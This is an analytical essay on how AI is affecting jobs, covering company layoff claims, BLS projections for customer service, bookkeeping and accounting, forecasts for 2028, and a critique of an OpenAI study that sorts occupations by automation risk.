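When a company attributes layoffs to AI, its statement is evidence of what it wants people to believe. AI may be the true cause, but it also sounds better to investors than lost customers or too much hiring in 2021. Companies that sell AI have a further motive to credit it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian account of outside researchers who questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study of its own hiring. The Guardian noted that Anthropic could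 go public as early as November. Anthropic attributes its smaller share of juniors to AI, but a company that triples in size may also hire experienced people because nobody has time to train beginners.

Counting the hours saved is a rough way to check such a claim. Suppose a support centre with 1,000 staff cuts 200 jobs and credits an AI tool. The tool finishes a third of customer chats, all simple ones that take half as long as the rest. Chats fill 30% of the staff's hours, so the tool saves 20% of the chat hours, or 6% of all hours, which is the work of 60 people. Something else must explain the other 140 cuts. The company may have made them in advance because it expects the tool to improve and save more hours, which might not happen.

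AI may have cost many jobs even though few companies mention it, because employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, as with bookkeeping clerks. The bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, equal to about 11% of that workforce. Leaving roughly half of those openings unfilled would have been enough to produce the whole fall of 148,000 jobs. In the invented support centre, ordinary departures would have covered the 60 jobs in about seven months.

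An analyst can test a company's claim that AI replaced jobs by looking at what the company does next. If it advertises the same jobs within a year, hires a contractor or opens an office in a cheaper country, the work still needed people. If the jobs stay vacant and the company serves about as many customers as before, the claim becomes more believable.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

Bookkeeping and accounting, the two occupations that the spreadsheet made famous, are still forecast to move in opposite directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects bookkeeping clerks to lose 5.6% of their jobs by 2035. Its most recent easily comparable forecast for accountants, from August 2025, is a gain of 72,800 jobs, or 5%, between 2024 and 2034, which would nearly offset the loss in bookkeeping.

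Neighbouring clerical jobs are shrinking faster. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a 15.9% fall in jobs for payroll and timekeeping clerks by 2035, which an analyst tracking only bookkeepers would miss. Word processors and typists are an example of how far an occupation can fall once its work has moved elsewhere. The same table lists 40,400 of them in 2025, down from 922,000 in 1984, and the bureau expects another third of those jobs to go.

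The bureau expects AI to affect accountants much as the spreadsheet did, taking over routine work such as data entry and making the advisory part of the job more prominent without reducing overall demand. Unlike a spreadsheet, however, AI can also draft the memo that goes with the figures. Richmond lists accountants among the exposed occupations that should remain human-led because of regulation, trust and liability. Those protect the accountant who signs the accounts more than the graduates who prepare the files. As with architects' interns, an analyst should watch how many graduates accounting firms hire for each licensed accountant.

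### Four forecasts for 2028

The forecasts below use the bureau's job counts, so anyone can check them. The confidence levels are rough judgments, set lower than the evidence on any one check might suggest because the checks did only moderately well on the past cases.

| Occupation | Forecast for 2028 | Confidence | What would overturn it | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | At least as many jobs as in 2025 (1.72 million), with fewer workers under 26 | 60% | Adverts for senior developers fall for two quarters running while output per developer keeps rising | June 2027, then every six months |
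| Customer service representatives | At least 5% fewer jobs than in 2025 (below 2.53 million) | 80% | The next two annual counts are level or higher | Late summer 2027 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Fewer than 1.5 million jobs | 80% | The count stops falling while small firms start buying bookkeeping for the first time | Late summer 2027 |
| Accountants and auditors | Within 5% of the 2024 count (1.58 million) | 55% | Firms cut graduate intake by a fifth or more, or many clients start filing without an accountant | Early 2028, after the autumn hiring season |

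The forecast for developers needs the most frequent checks because it depends on how much more software people buy and how much faster developers produce it, and both are changing quickly. The forecast could prove too high or too low. The late-summer dates match when the bureau usually releases its annual projections, and the next set, for 2026 to 2036, is due in 2027. The forecast for accountants is the least certain because accountants' own tasks are newly exposed to AI and counts of accountants have disagreed before.

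### OpenAI's sorting of 900 occupations

Richmond's study for OpenAI runs a similar exercise on 921 occupations, which cover nearly all American jobs. It starts with exposure, using 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. Richmond then adds the price elasticity of demand and whether a person remains necessary because the law requires a licensed human, the service depends on trust or care, or someone has to do physical work. The study ends by comparing the results with how people use ChatGPT at work.

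In the table of the four groups, "exposed" is the share of work time on tasks that AI could affect, and "in use" is the share of work time on exposed tasks for which people already use ChatGPT, by Richmond's estimate. The last column shows the change in unemployment among people from those jobs between early 2024 and early 2026, in percentage points.

| Group | What puts a job there | Share of jobs | Exposed | In use | Unemployment |
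|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | Exposed, no strong need for a person, weak demand | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 |
| Will reorganise | Exposed, a person needed, weak demand | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 |
| Grow with AI | Exposed, strong demand | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 |
| Less immediate change | No clear outcome yet | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 |

The high-risk group covers nearly 28 million of the 153.7 million jobs in OpenAI's figure. Richmond says the groups show where pressure may appear first and are not a forecast of job losses.

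The two added factors are the weak point, because a language model supplied them. Richmond used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify whether each occupation needs a person. To measure demand, Richmond had the model estimate how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. The estimates run from close to zero for firefighters to well above 1 for graphic designers and software developers. Richmond considers them largely consistent with published research, but the model's figures for teachers, 0.3 to 0.45, are roughly half the 0.72 that one study found in Wisconsin.

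Where pay is 40% of the price, elasticity must reach about 2.5 to keep the number of jobs from falling, and no value on Richmond's scale is that high. Some occupations in the "grow" group may therefore reorganise or shrink instead.

ChatGPT usage mostly tracks exposure, so it cannot confirm the framework's added step of separating jobs that will shrink from jobs that will grow. Richmond treats the usage data as support for the framework because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group as in jobs under less immediate pressure. But usage in the high-risk group (23.8%) is almost the same as in the group that should grow (22.7%). In all four groups, people use ChatGPT for between 22% and 31% of the exposed work.

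The unemployment figures are a weak test of the framework. Unemployment rose most in the group that should have changed least, which appears to contradict the framework, but that group includes many manual jobs, where unemployment tends to follow the state of the economy. Richmond also assigned unemployed people to their most recent occupation, so graduates who have never held a job do not appear in any group. If AI mainly stops employers from hiring beginners, this measure would miss most of the effect.

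Design offers an early test of the model's elasticities. The model rated graphic designers among the occupations whose customers would respond most to lower prices, yet Rachitsky found design openings at technology companies at a record low. This test is far from conclusive, because those openings are mostly for people who design apps and websites, and prices may not have fallen yet. But it is a reason to measure demand for a particular occupation before relying on the model's figure.

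The bureau also sorted occupations in August 2026, but claimed much less. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside measures into four levels of relative exposure. The bureau warns that the levels do not separate automation from augmentation or forecast employment. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the highest level. They include customer service representatives, whose jobs the bureau expects to fall by 5%, and web developers, whose jobs it expects to grow by nearly 4%. The bureau's system and OpenAI's are not independent, since both use the same 2023 task ratings. Three of the bureau's five measures reflect what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier.

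OpenAI has an interest in how people interpret these results. A finding that only 18% of jobs are at high risk may reassure governments that are deciding how strictly to regulate the company. The large gap between what AI could do and what people use it for also indicates how much more use of ChatGPT the company could sell. Richmond is open about the limits of the elasticities, and the appendix describes the question clearly enough for an outsider to put it to another company's model. The least trustworthy classifications are those of occupations that change groups when the model changes.
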